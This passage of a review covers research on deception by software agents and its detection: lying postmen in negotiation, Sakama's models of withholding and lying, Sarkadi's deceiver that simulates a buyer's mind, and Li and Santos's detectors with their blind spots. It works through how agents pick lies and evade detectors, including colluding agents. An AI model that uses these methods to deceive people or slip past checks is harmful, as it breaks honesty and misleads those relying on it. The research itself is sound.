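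Another example is closer to what lie detection requires. Bob shoots a man who threatened him with a knife, and the police discover that the knife was fake. Under the law in the example, Bob acted in self-defence if he believed he was in imminent danger. In the program's default rules, people normally feel safe in a good area, but a menacing man with a knife overrides this, and noticing that the knife is fake overrides that in turn. Although the knife is fake in either case, the program concludes that Bob believed he was in danger if he hadn't noticed this, and that he didn't believe it if he had.

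The same reasoning could distinguish the two sellers who both say "oak" about a laminate floor. The buyer's program would need a record of what each seller read and a default rule that people normally believe what they read. It would then derive that the seller who read the laminate invoice believed the floor was laminate, and that the one who read the previous owner's papers believed it was oak. Balduccini and colleagues did not try this. Their example also assumes that a reliable witness saw everything from Bob's position, and a buyer rarely has such a witness.

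The logic-program approach still leaves out the speaker's intent. *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for a related task that includes it. A system receives a possible lie and the relevant facts, and has to judge the statement against both the facts and the speaker's intent. The system doesn't translate the statement into a logic program.

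Before the solver can run, a person or a language model has to translate each statement into the logic program's terms. If John says "we never had much money when I was growing up", the translator has to decide whether this means statement(poor, 0). If they encode it that way but John didn't mean it, because his parents have since become rich, the program will check his actions against a claim he never made.

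## Finding dishonesty in negotiation and argument

When agents negotiate in a fixed format, a program can read their lists and offers directly. Checking them for lies is harder, because they usually describe things that only the sender can observe, such as the jobs it has to do or the lowest price it would accept. Some researchers have asked which lies the negotiation would expose. Others have looked for rules under which an agent gains nothing by lying, so that there would be few lies to detect.

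### Postmen who misreport their letters

In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) study both questions with two software agents that act as postmen. Each leaves the post office with a set of letters, delivers them and returns, aiming only to keep the distance it travels short. Before setting out, the agents can reduce that distance by exchanging letters. Neither can look into the other's bag, so they negotiate over the letters each declares.

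The shortest round trip that delivers a set of letters T has length c(T). An agent that starts with T and agrees to deliver D instead gains c(T) − c(D), the distance it saves. The agents choose the division of letters that gives the largest product of their two gains, a standard solution in bargaining theory. They break ties by choosing the division with the larger total gain, and any remaining ties by tossing a coin.

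An agent can misreport its letters in three ways:

- It hides a letter that it has to deliver.
- It declares a phantom, a letter that doesn't exist and that it can't produce.
- It declares a decoy, a letter that doesn't exist but that it can write if anyone asks for it.

Hiding a letter is withholding information, while declaring a phantom or a decoy is lying. A decoy is especially hard to catch because the liar can make his claim true before anyone checks it. In the examples below, "he" is the agent who may lie and "she" is his honest partner.

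Suppose two agents each have letters for house a, 2 km from the post office, and house b, 1 km away in another direction. Each would travel 6 km to deliver its own letters and return. The best division of the work sends one agent to a and the other to b, and a coin toss decides who gets the shorter trip, so each expects to travel 3 km.

He now claims to have a letter for house c as well, 3 km beyond b. She won't agree to go there, because the 8 km round trip is longer than her original route. So she takes a, and he takes b and c. He walks to b, turns round and gets home after 2 km. She can't tell that he never went to c.

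### A lottery that exposes phantoms

The phantom works because the liar can make sure that he keeps the invented letter. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore consider a lottery, in which the agents put all the declared letters in one pile and one of them delivers everything. They negotiate only over p, the probability that he is the one who does so. Let c₁ be the length of his declared route, c₂ the length of hers, and C the length of the route for the whole pile. In domains like this one, the best bargain gives both agents the same expected gain:

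c₁ − pC = c₂ − (1 − p)C, and so p = 1/2 + (c₁ − c₂)/(2C)

If both are honest about houses a and b, then c₁, c₂ and C are all 6 km, so p = 1/2 and he expects to travel 3 km. If he adds the phantom, c₁ and C rise to 12 km and p rises to 3/4. Delivering the real letters still takes only 6 km, so he now expects to travel 4.5 km. There is also a one-in-four chance that she gets the pile and asks for a letter he can't hand over.

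Hiding a letter can also benefit an agent when the agents simply divide the letters. For example, suppose two agents deliver letters on a ring road 8 km long that starts and ends at the post office. The first has letters for two houses, one 1 km along the road and the other 3 km along in the opposite direction. The second has a letter for the house halfway round. Each would travel 8 km alone. If both are honest, one of them does the whole round while the other stays behind, so the first agent expects to travel 4 km. If he hides the letter for the nearer house, his declared route is only 6 km, so he can refuse to do the 8 km round. The second agent then takes all the declared letters, and the first travels 2 km to deliver the hidden one.

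Under the lottery, the same trick gives p = 3/8. He travels 8 km if he gets the pile and still has to make his 2 km trip if he doesn't, so he expects to travel 4.25 km, slightly more than if he had been honest.

An agent can gain by inventing a decoy letter even when a lottery decides who delivers the whole pile. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, his own route is 6 km, hers is 4 km and the route for the whole pile is 7 km. If he is honest, he gets the pile with probability p = 9/14 and expects to travel 4.5 km. If he instead invents a letter for a house that is on his own route but off the best route for the whole pile, his declared route stays at 6 km, the declared route for the pile rises to 9 km, and p falls to 11/18. When he gets the pile, he skips the invented letter and travels 7 km, so his expected distance falls to about 4.28 km. When she gets it, he writes the letter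 and hands it over.

| Lie | Distance he expects if honest | Distance he expects if lying | What she can discover under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letter | 4 km | 4.25 km | Nothing |
| Phantom | 3 km | 4.5 km | A missing letter, with probability 1/4 |
| Decoy | 4.5 km | 4.28 km | Nothing |

### When no lie pays

The decoy worked because the invented letter added nothing to his own route and 2 km to the joint one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a domain concave if an extra job never adds more to a list of jobs than to a part of that list. An invented job then raises c₁ by at least as much as it raises C. By the formula for p, his chance of having to do everything can't fall, so he can't gain. They prove that in concave domains with two agents and this kind of lottery, no lie benefits the liar, including any combination of the three.

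Sending faxes is concave if the agents pay only for each connection, because a further fax to Paris costs one connection, or nothing if the agent is already connecting to Paris. Delivering letters isn't concave in general, but it is if the streets form a tree, with no loops. *The case of the lying postman* reports that an agent never gains from decoys on such a map. It also reports that an agent can gain by hiding letters if the agents may draw lots over other ways of dividing the letters, and not only over who delivers them all.

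Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that, under lotteries, a phantom always has some risk of being discovered in domains like the postmen's, where combining two sets of jobs never takes more work than doing them separately. A large enough penalty will therefore deter agents from declaring phantoms. If a phantom would save an agent 1 km on average and the other agent would discover it one time in four, the penalty has to be equivalent to more than 4 km. The rarer discovery is, the larger the penalty has to be. But an agent that misread an address and declared a letter by honest mistake would receive the same penalty.

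Requiring a signed receipt from every addressee would catch more lies. The phantom was safe when the agents simply divided the letters, but with receipts the liar would have to write a letter for house c and walk 8 km to deliver it. The decoy would no longer help him either, because he would have to visit the extra house whenever he got the pile, for an average walk of 5.5 km. Receipts don't reveal hidden letters, since she doesn't know which receipts to ask for. To find those, she would need the post office's own list of the letters it gave him.

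These results depend on two agents that minimise expected distance, know the costs and keep to the agreed deal. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) analysed a different setting, in which agents rearrange blocks and one agent's goal can conflict with the other's. They found that an agent can benefit from lying in some scenarios.

### Sakama's dishonest speaker

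A seller can choose among many facts to mention, omit or invent, whereas the postmen can lie only about their list of letters. Sakama modelled the seller's choice with logic programs. In Heidenreich's summary of the model, the speaker has a body of knowledge K and a set D of possible disinformation. K either shows each item in D to be false or leaves it open.

The speaker also has a goal g. It may want to convey g although g doesn't follow from K, or to keep g from coming out although it does. To do so, it replaces K with

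(K \ J) ∪ I

where J is a set of facts it leaves out and I is a set of items it adds from D. The speaker is lying if K shows that at least one item in I is false. If I contains something but K leaves all of it open, the speaker is bullshitting. If I is empty, the speaker is only withholding information.

Suppose the seller wants the buyer to conclude that the flat is worth the asking price. His K contains these facts and rules, where "not damp" again means that nothing makes the reasoner believe the flat is damp:

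- sunny.
- damp.
- laminate.
- ¬oak ← laminate.
- worth ← sunny, not damp.
- worth ← oak.
- worth ← quiet.

K does not support "worth", because the flat is damp, the floor isn't oak, and the seller knows nothing about the neighbours. He has three simple ways to change that:

| Kind of dishonesty | Leaves out (J) | Adds (I) |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | damp | nothing |
| Bullshit | nothing | quiet |
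| Lie | laminate | oak |

To lie, the seller has to leave out "laminate" as well as add "oak", because otherwise his story would contain both "oak" and "¬oak". The model shows what he must keep the buyer from finding out. Sakama's order of preference puts withholding first, bullshit second and lying last. Under this order, the seller would not mention the damp, and a check for false statements would miss the omission.

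Sakama (2011), in *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction*, distinguishes two aims a speaker may have. In deductive dishonesty, the speaker wants the listener to reach a wrong conclusion, as in the example. In abductive dishonesty, the speaker wants to keep the listener from finding the correct explanation for something she has noticed. If the buyer remarks on a musty smell, the seller might say that the last owner kept dogs, so that she doesn't think of damp. Sakama computes both with extended abduction. Ordinary abduction searches for facts to add that would explain an observation, and extended abduction can also remove facts. A program can therefore work out which omissions and inventions would achieve a speaker's goal.

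### From statements back to beliefs

A detector would have to run this model backwards, from what the seller said to the K, J and I that produced it. One natural rule is to choose the explanation that assumes the least dishonesty, meaning the fewest omissions and inventions.

On its own, this rule never identifies a speaker as dishonest. Suppose the seller says that the neighbours are quiet. If K contains "quiet", he has changed nothing. If K contains neither "quiet" nor "¬quiet", he has added one item. If K contains "¬quiet", he has left out one item and added another. The honest explanation therefore needs the fewest changes. The same is true of any consistent story, because some possible K always matches it.

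The search becomes useful once the buyer can independently establish part of K. Suppose she finds a surveyor's report of damp with the seller's notes in the margin. K then contains "damp", and the smallest explanation for his silence is that he left it out. If the report were still in its sealed envelope, she couldn't assume that K contained "damp", and his silence might be innocent.

Even with a known K, the smallest explanation may be wrong. It is a sensible guess if the speaker follows Sakama's order of preference, but not if he invents more than he needs to. The model also distinguishes withheld facts from irrelevant ones only by the speaker's goal. The seller leaves out thousands of facts about the flat, so the buyer can't tell which omissions matter until she knows what he wants her to conclude.

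### Arguments that attack each other

In a negotiation the buyer can also challenge what the seller says and see how he defends it. Abstract argumentation represents such a dispute as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. There are several rules for deciding which arguments to accept. The most cautious, called grounded semantics, accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the rest.

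Suppose the seller argues that the floor is oak because the listing describes it as oak (argument a). The buyer replies that an invoice lists laminate (b), which attacks a, so the rule accepts b and rejects a. The seller then says that the invoice was for flat 5 (c). Nothing attacks c, so the rule accepts it, rejects b and accepts a again. Finally, the buyer points out that the invoice is addressed to flat 4 (d), which attacks c. The rule now rejects c, accepts b again and rejects a.

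The buyer has now refuted the seller, but she hasn't shown that he lied, since he may have confused two invoices. To accuse him of lying, she needs a separate argument, such as "you signed this invoice, so you knew which flat it was for" (e). He can attack e too, perhaps by saying that he signs forty invoices a day without reading them. If the rule accepts e only when it survives such replies, he has a chance to defend himself. The method still isn't sound, because it can wrongly label an honest seller a liar if he has no reply ready, and it can miss a fluent liar who has several.

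Questioning can also strain a liar's memory. An agent that invents supporting arguments, as Sklar, Parsons and Davies's modified "assert" allows, has to remember which ones it gave to each partner. The more questions the buyer asks, the more inventions the liar has to keep consistent. But a program with a good database can do this easily, so questioning probably strains software less than people.

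### Rules that make honesty the best argument

Heidenreich also describes a model by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues that treats argument as a game. Agent i has a true set of arguments A_i and reveals a set A_i*, which may differ from A_i. Each agent has preferences over which arguments the group finally accepts. The aim is to find rules under which every agent does best by revealing its true set, A_i* = A_i. This is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of game theory that Zlotkin and Rosenschein also drew on.

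Under grounded semantics, an agent can sometimes gain by hiding an argument. Suppose the seller argues that the price is fair because the floor is new. The buyer attacks this by pointing to scratches. A letting agent defends the seller by saying that visitors made the scratches last week. The seller knows that nobody has entered the flat for months, and he would normally say so, because it shows that the flat is secure. But saying so would defeat the letting agent's argument, which would restore the buyer's argument and defeat the seller's own argument about the price. If he cares most about the price, he will keep quiet.

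The problem is a chain of three attacks that leads from one of his arguments to another. Under grounded semantics, revealing an argument can make another argument lose its acceptance only if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. If the number is even, the new argument helps by attacking an attacker. An agent therefore never loses an accepted argument by revealing another if no odd chain connects its own arguments. If it only wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, it gains nothing by hiding one.

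A designer can rarely be sure that this condition holds. The chains pass through other people's arguments, which the designer doesn't know in advance, and agents may care about some arguments more than others, as the seller does. The result also covers only hidden arguments. If the seller invents the claim that the invoice was for flat 5, grounded semantics treats it like any other argument until someone attacks it. The rules would need an outside check with a penalty to deter inventions, just as the postmen need someone to ask for the phantom letter.

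### Agents that model each other's minds

So far, the buyer has judged the seller's messages without asking what he is trying to make her believe. In *Deception* (2018), Sarkadi argues that an artificial agent needs theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, both to deceive and to detect deception. His example is a person who hates tea but drinks it in front of a friend every day. The friend sees only this behaviour and reasonably concludes that the person likes tea. If she knew that the person intended to deceive her, she would interpret the behaviour differently.

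The example shows why behaviour can mislead, but not how the friend could learn the intention. She would have to infer it from evidence too, perhaps a possible motive or a café receipt for coffee.

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) turns the idea into programs for a deceiver and an interrogator. In the flat example, the deceiver is a seller who believes that the floor isn't oak and that the flat isn't worth the asking price. He wants the buyer to believe that it is worth the price, and he knows that she would infer this if she believed the floor was oak. When she asks about the floor, his program simulates what she would conclude from each possible answer, looks for one that leads to the belief he wants, and selects "oak".

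Before giving it, he estimates his chance of success:

θ = α · β · γ

where α is her trust in him, β is his communicative skill and γ is his confidence in his model of her mind. A cautious deceiver lies only if θ is at least 0.75, and a reckless one if it is at least 0.25. Otherwise he tells the truth.

The buyer's program is much simpler. If she doesn't know the answer and thinks he does, she asks. If her trust is high enough, she believes his answer, and if not, she believes the opposite. The threshold is 0.25 for a credulous buyer and 0.75 for a sceptical one.

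Sarkadi and colleagues work through a case with α = 0.4, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.8, so θ is about 0.26. The cautious seller decides not to risk a lie and truthfully says that the floor isn't oak. The sceptical buyer doesn't trust him, concludes that it is oak, and decides that the flat is worth the price. With the same numbers, the four combinations of seller and buyer give these results:

| Seller | What he says | Credulous buyer believes | Sceptical buyer believes |
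|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Not oak | Not oak | Oak |
| Reckless | Oak | Oak | Not oak |

Sarkadi and colleagues call the sceptic's mistake about the cautious seller "unintended deception". But the seller had given up trying to mislead her by the time he answered, so her mistake is better described as a false belief that she caused herself.

Scepticism is even less useful against cautious deceivers than the table suggests. None of the three factors in θ can exceed 1, so θ can reach 0.75 only if α is at least 0.75. A cautious deceiver who judges a buyer's trust correctly therefore lies to her only when she trusts him enough that she would believe him even as a sceptic. The sceptic never catches his lies, but she rejects his true answers whenever her trust is below 0.75.

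The fault lies in the rule of believing the opposite, because the buyer's verdict depends only on her general trust in the seller and not on the particular answer. The rule therefore flags either everything he says or nothing, and when it flags everything, its precision is the share of his statements that are lies. It would be safer to return "unknown", as Son and colleagues' observer does when the evidence is inconclusive. The 2019 paper also takes α, β and γ as given and leaves their calculation to other work.

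The buyer could do better by running the seller's simulation herself. If he wants to sell, he has a reason to say "oak" whatever the floor is made of, so his answer is weak evidence about the floor, but it gives her no reason to conclude that the floor is laminate. An answer against his interest, such as "it's only laminate", is more believable, yet the sceptic in the table rejects it.

### What the programs record about a speaker

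Sarkadi and colleagues implemented their model in Jason, a platform for agents written in an extended version of AgentSpeak. An agent stores believes(seller, laminate) if it thinks the seller believes the floor is laminate. It can also record that the seller does not believe something, or that he would infer one thing from another. If the seller believes neither a statement nor its negation, a rule classes him as ignorant about it, and this ignorance separates bullshit from lying.

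Jason also labels each belief with its source, so the seller's claim becomes oak[source(seller)]. The implementation uses a rule to infer from this label that the seller believes the floor is oak. The rule assumes sincerity, as FIPA did, so an agent that relied only on it to learn what the seller believes could never detect that he was lying.

The agent could use the same notation to detect lies if it had another source of information about the seller's beliefs, such as a record of what he has read. If that record led the agent to store believes(seller, laminate), the mismatch with oak[source(seller)] would suggest a lie. The agent would have to switch off the rule that assumes sincerity, or it would attribute both beliefs to the seller.

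### Sarkadi's proposal to analyse competing explanations

In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sarkadi proposes a broader framework, DAMAS, for modelling and explaining deception in societies of people and machines. He argues against relying on outward cues such as fleeting facial expressions, which help people detect deception only slightly better than chance, according to research he cites. He says analysts should instead consider what each party knew, what it wanted and the context in which it spoke. DAMAS would combine computer models of these factors with methods intelligence analysts use to find the best explanation of a set of events.

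The main one is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation that conflicts with the least evidence. For the seller who said "oak", the table might look like this:

| Evidence | He lied | He was mistaken | He had no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| He told the buyer "oak" | Fits | Fits | Fits |
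| The previous owner's papers say "oak" | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| An opened laminate invoice is in his files | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
| He told another customer "laminate" the day before | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |

The message fits every explanation, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Counting only the evidence for an explanation would hide this. An analyst who already suspected the seller might take all four rows as confirmation, although only the last two point clearly to a lie.

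Sarkadi notes that analysts find the method tedious and mentally demanding. Five explanations and 40 pieces of evidence require 200 judgements. A program could keep the table up to date and simulate what a liar or a mistaken seller would have done. Someone would still have to list the explanations, and if the invoice was for a different flat and nobody had listed that possibility, the program would choose among the wrong ones.

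A deceiver can also plan for the analysis. If the seller puts a forged delivery note for oak boards in his files, an analyst who takes it as genuine will count it as evidence that he made an honest mistake. The analyst therefore has to add another explanation to the table, that the seller planted the note, and look for evidence he couldn't easily have forged, such as the supplier's own records.

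## Comparing an agent's opinions with predictions from other agents

Other agents' opinions can also provide evidence of what a sender believes, and the sender doesn't control those opinions. Eugene Santos has worked on this idea since 2004, first with Gregory Johnson and later with Deqing Li at Dartmouth College. Their work, which Heidenreich's review omits, produced implemented detection algorithms.

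### Predicting an opinion

Johnson and Santos (2004), in *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I*, allowed for the possibility that an agent may pass on false information to achieve its own goals. Most knowledge-based systems of the time assumed that every expert who contributed to them acted in good faith. Johnson and Santos also separated detecting deception from analysing it, so a detector only has to flag an unexpected opinion, and a later stage can determine why it was unexpected.

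*Toward detecting deception in intelligent systems* (Santos and Johnson, 2004) uses an algorithm from collaborative filtering, the technique that recommends films to people based on the ratings of others with similar tastes, to predict an agent's opinions. If two agents' opinions have been correlated in the past, one agent's opinion on a new question helps predict the other's. *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems* (Santos and Li, 2010) uses these correlations to predict how an agent will reason. If the agent's actual answer is far from the prediction, the agent may have manipulated its answer.

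This method compares an agent's behavior with its own past behavior, not with the truth or the majority view. An agent that has always disagreed with everyone else raises suspicion if it suddenly agrees, but not if it disagrees again.

For the prediction, Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, used GroupLens, an algorithm that Paul Resnick and colleagues published in 1994 to predict how readers would rate news articles. Its prediction for agent i is

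x̂_i = m_i + Σ_k w_ik (x_k − m_k) / Σ_k |w_ik|

where x_k is the opinion of another agent k on the new question, m_i and m_k are the two agents' average past opinions, and w_ik is the correlation between their past opinions. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

Suppose a marketplace asks three agents how likely it is that each of five flats has a solid oak floor, and wants to check what the seller's agent said about flat 5.

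| Agent | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 | Flat 4 | Average of 1–4 | Correlation with seller's agent | Flat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | | 0.9 |
| Insurer's | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lender's | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

On flat 5, the insurer's agent is 0.3 below its average. It usually agrees with the seller's agent, so this lowers the prediction. The lender's agent is 0.3 above its average, but it usually disagrees with the seller's agent, so this lowers the prediction too:

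0.5 + (0.8 × (−0.3) + (−0.6) × 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

The seller's agent said 0.9, which is 0.7 too high. To judge whether that is a lot, the marketplace needs to know how wrong the predictions usually are. For the first four flats, the formula misses by about 0.2, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.09, and the standard deviation of these errors is about 0.18. The answer for flat 5 is therefore almost four standard deviations from the prediction. Li and Santos used a threshold of three in 2012, so their detector would flag it. (Four flats are far too few for a reliable estimate, and their experiment used 100 past cases.)

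Santos and Li report that the method was effective in their 2010 experiments, and that several factors affected the detection rate. They also ran preliminary tests with more than one deceiver, and with both disinformation and misinformation, which usually mean deliberate and accidental falsehoods. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, the seller's agent would also have said 0.9 if it had honestly misread a photograph.

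### How a liar reasons

Li and Santos (2011), in *Deception detection in human reasoning*, proposed a method that finds answers inconsistent with what was expected, explains the reasoning that led to them, and uses cues in that reasoning to estimate how likely deception is.

Their 2012 paper argues that reasoning is better evidence than wording. A liar can choose words carefully, and the question often dictates part of the answer. Distorting the reasoning convincingly is harder, because the liar has to work out what the listener expects and remember it. As with questioning, these tasks are less of a problem for software.

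Li told The Dartmouth that the approach grew out of her work on systems that simulate what a person knows (*Thayer researchers develop method of detecting lies*, 2019). The 2012 model represents this knowledge as a Bayesian network, which consists of statements joined by arrows. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of answers to the statements pointing to it. A program can fix the known answers and calculate the probabilities of the rest.

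Suppose the seller thinks there is a 20% chance that the floor is oak. He also thinks the flat has a 90% chance of being worth the asking price if the floor is oak, and a 5% chance if it is laminate. His honest probability that the flat is worth the price is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%.

According to Li and Santos, a deceiver starts from the conclusion he wants and fits his other statements to it. When the seller adds "the flat is worth the price" to his network as if it were evidence and recalculates, the probability of oak rises to 0.18/0.22, or about 82%. His story is coherent because he applies the same rules as an honest person, but he applies them to a conclusion he never believed.

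In the model, the speaker asserts a statement if its probability is above 0.66, denies it if the probability is below 0.34, and has no view in between. Li and Santos admit that these thresholds are arbitrary and say they chose them to divide the scale into three equal parts. With these thresholds, the seller would honestly say that the floor isn't oak, but after supposing the conclusion he says that it is.

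Calculating the probability of each answer separately can produce a set of answers that can't all be true. If ten people enter a lottery with exactly one winner, each has a 90% chance of losing, so choosing the more probable outcome for each person would mean that nobody wins. To avoid this, Li and Santos's program first finds the most probable complete set of answers. It then recalculates the probability of each answer with all the others fixed.

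### Comparing a speaker with himself and with others

The model makes two comparisons. A correlation network links the speaker to agents whose past opinions help predict his own. The program uses it to measure what Li and Santos call inconsistency, the gap between his stated opinion and the predicted one. A consensus network links him to honest agents who reach the same conclusion. The gap between his supporting statements and theirs is his "untruthfulness", although it measures how unusual his story is, not whether it is false.

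The seller who falsely says "oak" should be inconsistent, because agents who normally agree with him expect laminate. He may also forget a detail and still say that a damp mop is enough, whereas real owners of oak floors might talk about oiling them. His story would then differ from those of honest sellers who also think their flats are worth the price.

Li and Santos use the two measures to separate deception from harmless surprises:

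| | Supporting statements match those of honest agents with the same conclusion | Supporting statements differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker says what his peers' opinions predict** | Ordinary honesty | Innovation |
| **Speaker departs from the prediction** | Change of mind | Deception or random error |

To separate deception from random error, which they call misinformation, Li and Santos propose three hypotheses:

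- A liar's changes spread. When he changes one statement, he also adjusts those closely connected to it, and the effect fades with distance.
- The statements he changes most tend to be convincing, while the unconvincing ones are mostly details he left alone because he didn't realise they mattered. The two measures should therefore have a negative correlation. He can also overdo a detail that honest people ignore, which would be an exception.
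- His changes serve his conclusion. They are the answers one would expect from someone who already accepted it.

### The simulated court case

Li and Santos tested the hypotheses by simulating a character from a Hong Kong television drama, a plaintiff who falsely accuses a man of rape. They chose fiction because real cases and laboratory surveys either lacked ground truth or provided too little information about how the speaker reasoned.

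Her network has 16 statements, four of which the program treats as established evidence. Li and Santos also built a network for a genuine victim, which had the same conditional probabilities and differed only in the starting probabilities of two background facts. They made 29 honest agents by altering the two networks, and gave each agent 100 past stories without deception. For comparison, they produced stories with honest errors by randomly changing the program's answers.

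The plaintiff's false story differed from her honest one in nine of the 12 statements that weren't evidence. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the program flagged eight of the nine and none of the three she hadn't changed. The one it missed scored 2.93, and the highest score for an unchanged statement was 0.48, so a slightly lower threshold would have classified all 12 correctly. The statements she didn't change were the ones with weak links to the rest, as the first hypothesis predicts. But the 12 statements come from one simulated speaker, so this result doesn't show how often the program would detect liars in general.

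The evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker. The correlation between inconsistency and untruthfulness was −0.52 in the deceptive story, against 0.31 to 0.98 in the stories with random errors. This difference depends on two background details that the plaintiff had left unchanged and a genuine victim would have described differently. The published scores for the other ten statements alone give a correlation of about +0.35, within the range for random errors. The hypothesis predicts such oversights, but a liar who happened to get both details right would have looked like someone making random mistakes.

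For the third hypothesis, the program used past stories to predict each flagged statement from the conclusion and the evidence. Six of the seven flagged statements in the deceptive story matched the prediction, compared with none of the three in a sample story with random errors. But Li and Santos had programmed their deceiver to start from her conclusion, so her answers were almost bound to fit it. The result shows that the program can recognise this kind of reasoning in a simulation, but not whether real liars reason this way.

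The 2012 paper also has no rule for combining the three signs into a verdict. Li and Santos left the design of detection methods based on their hypotheses to future work.

### An honest error that spreads

Random changes make an easy test, because honest errors often aren't random. The second seller, who trusted the previous owner's papers, has one false belief and reasons sensibly from it. Because he thinks the floor is oak, he also thinks that the flat is worth more and that the floor needs oiling. His error affects related statements and supports his conclusion, just as a lie would. Li and Santos note that reasoning from a supposition can be identical to reasoning from a belief.

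If the agents who normally agree with this seller haven't seen the papers, they will predict "laminate", and the correlation network will flag him. Only the consensus network could then clear him, because his whole story should resemble the stories of honest people who believe their floors are oak.

The same applies to a speaker who has changed his mind. Li and Santos argue that a real change of mind makes him inconsistent with his past but leaves his supporting statements convincing. This distinguishes him from a liar only if the consensus network flags the liar's supporting statements as unconvincing. In the court case, the plaintiff's three unconvincing statements scored only 0.95, 1.44 and 1.59 standard deviations. At the threshold of three used for inconsistency, the consensus network would have flagged nothing, and her lie would have passed for a change of mind.

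Li and Santos attribute the low scores to having made the two belief networks so similar. A liar who understands the subject less well might make larger mistakes, but they didn't simulate one. They also didn't simulate an honest speaker who changed his mind, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag such a speaker as deceptive.

### The 2019 study of intent

Li and Santos later tried the approach on data from people in a 2019 paper, described in Neuroscience News' *A new way to know liars’ intent*. They used a 2009 survey of 100 people's opinions on controversial topics and a 2011 collection of 800 real and 400 fictitious reviews of 20 hotels. They distinguish deception from honest error by the speaker's intent, which they try to recognise from patterns of reasoning.

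Santos said that, as far as the researchers knew, their algorithm was the only one that both detects deception and distinguishes malicious acts from benign ones. Li said that models based on intent were more reliable than those based on changes in wording or differences between people. People produced the new data, which partly addresses the objection to the simulated court case.

Not all of them test lying in the strict sense, though. Someone who writes that a hotel room was quiet without having stayed there probably has no belief about the noise, so the statement is bullshit with intent. Any claim to have been a guest is still a lie. A detector that recognises invented reviews may therefore be worse at recognising a guest who heard the traffic all night and denies it.

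The researchers illustrate intent with the film *Ocean's Eleven*. Thieves tell the owner of a vault that they will take only half the money if he doesn't call the police. They expect him to call, and when he does, they arrive disguised as police and take everything. An observer who thought they wanted to keep the police away would misunderstand why they made the offer. To judge whether a statement serves the speaker's goal, a program has to identify that goal correctly, and it may differ from the conclusion the speaker argues for.

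### Bad histories and dishonest peers

The main limitation that Neuroscience News reports is that measuring how far speakers depart from their past arguments takes a lot of data. Someone who sells only one flat in their life has no useful history, and neither does an agent that uses a new name for every sale.

A long history of opinions helps only if those opinions were honest. GroupLens measures each agent against its own average, so it adapts to constant exaggeration. Suppose the seller's agent had always added 0.2 to its honest opinion. Its average would be 0.7 instead of 0.5, its correlations with the other agents would be the same, and the prediction for flat 5 would be 0.4. If its honest opinion of flat 5 were 0.2 and it added 0.2 as usual, it would report 0.4 and the detector would find no deviation. Li and Santos exclude this case by assuming that the past data contain no deception.

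A program with access to the other agents' opinions can also calculate how large a lie would go undetected. If the prediction is 0.2 and the threshold is three standard deviations, the seller's agent in the first example could claim up to about 0.73 for flat 5 without being flagged.

A seller's agent can tell a larger lie without being detected if other agents lie too. If the insurer's agent also says 0.9, the prediction rises from 0.2 to about 0.54. The seller's answer of 0.9 is then only two standard deviations above the prediction, and the detector accepts it. The other agents can also frame an honest seller's agent. If the insurer's agent says 1.0 and the lender's says 0.1, the prediction is 0.9, so the detector flags the seller's agent for honestly answering 0.2. Two dishonest agents are enough here because there are only two predictors. They would have less influence in a larger group,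 unless many of its members were copies of one program.

The consensus network has a similar problem. It is supposed to contain honest agents who reach the speaker's conclusion, but every seller has a reason to conclude that his flat is worth the asking price. In a market full of dishonest sellers, their stories would fill the network, and an honest seller who mentioned the damp would look unusual. Choosing agents whose honesty someone has checked would avoid this, but it requires the independent knowledge that the marketplace was meant to work without.

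## Deception defined by cause and effect in games

Li and Santos's detector needs a long record of honest opinions before it can judge a new one. An investigator who can rerun an agent in changed circumstances doesn't need such a record, because the agent's reactions are evidence of what it believes and wants. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this idea to define belief, intention and deception by behaviour alone, whereas in the modal logics someone has to supply the beliefs and intentions.

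### A game drawn as a graph

A structural causal game is a diagram of what affects what, together with the numbers needed to calculate the results. Its chance variables are facts that no agent chooses, its decision variables are the agents' choices, and its utility variables are the points each agent receives. A solid arrow means that one variable affects another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before choosing. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing based on what it sees.

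An intervention sets the value of one variable and leaves the other rules of the game unchanged. For example, an investigator can make one agent stay passive whatever it sees, and calculate how well the other agent would then do. Observing that the agent stayed passive is different, because that would also be evidence about what it had seen.

Ward and colleagues' main example is a war game. The sender is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the sender knows its type. The sender either defends, which signals that it is strong, or retreats, which signals that it is weak. The receiver sees this choice and then attacks or holds back.

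The sender gets 2 points if the receiver doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The receiver gets 1 point for attacking a weak sender or not attacking a strong one. In the table, the sender's points come first.

| Sender's type | Sender's action | Receiver attacks | Receiver holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defends | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong | Retreats | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
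| Weak | Defends | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
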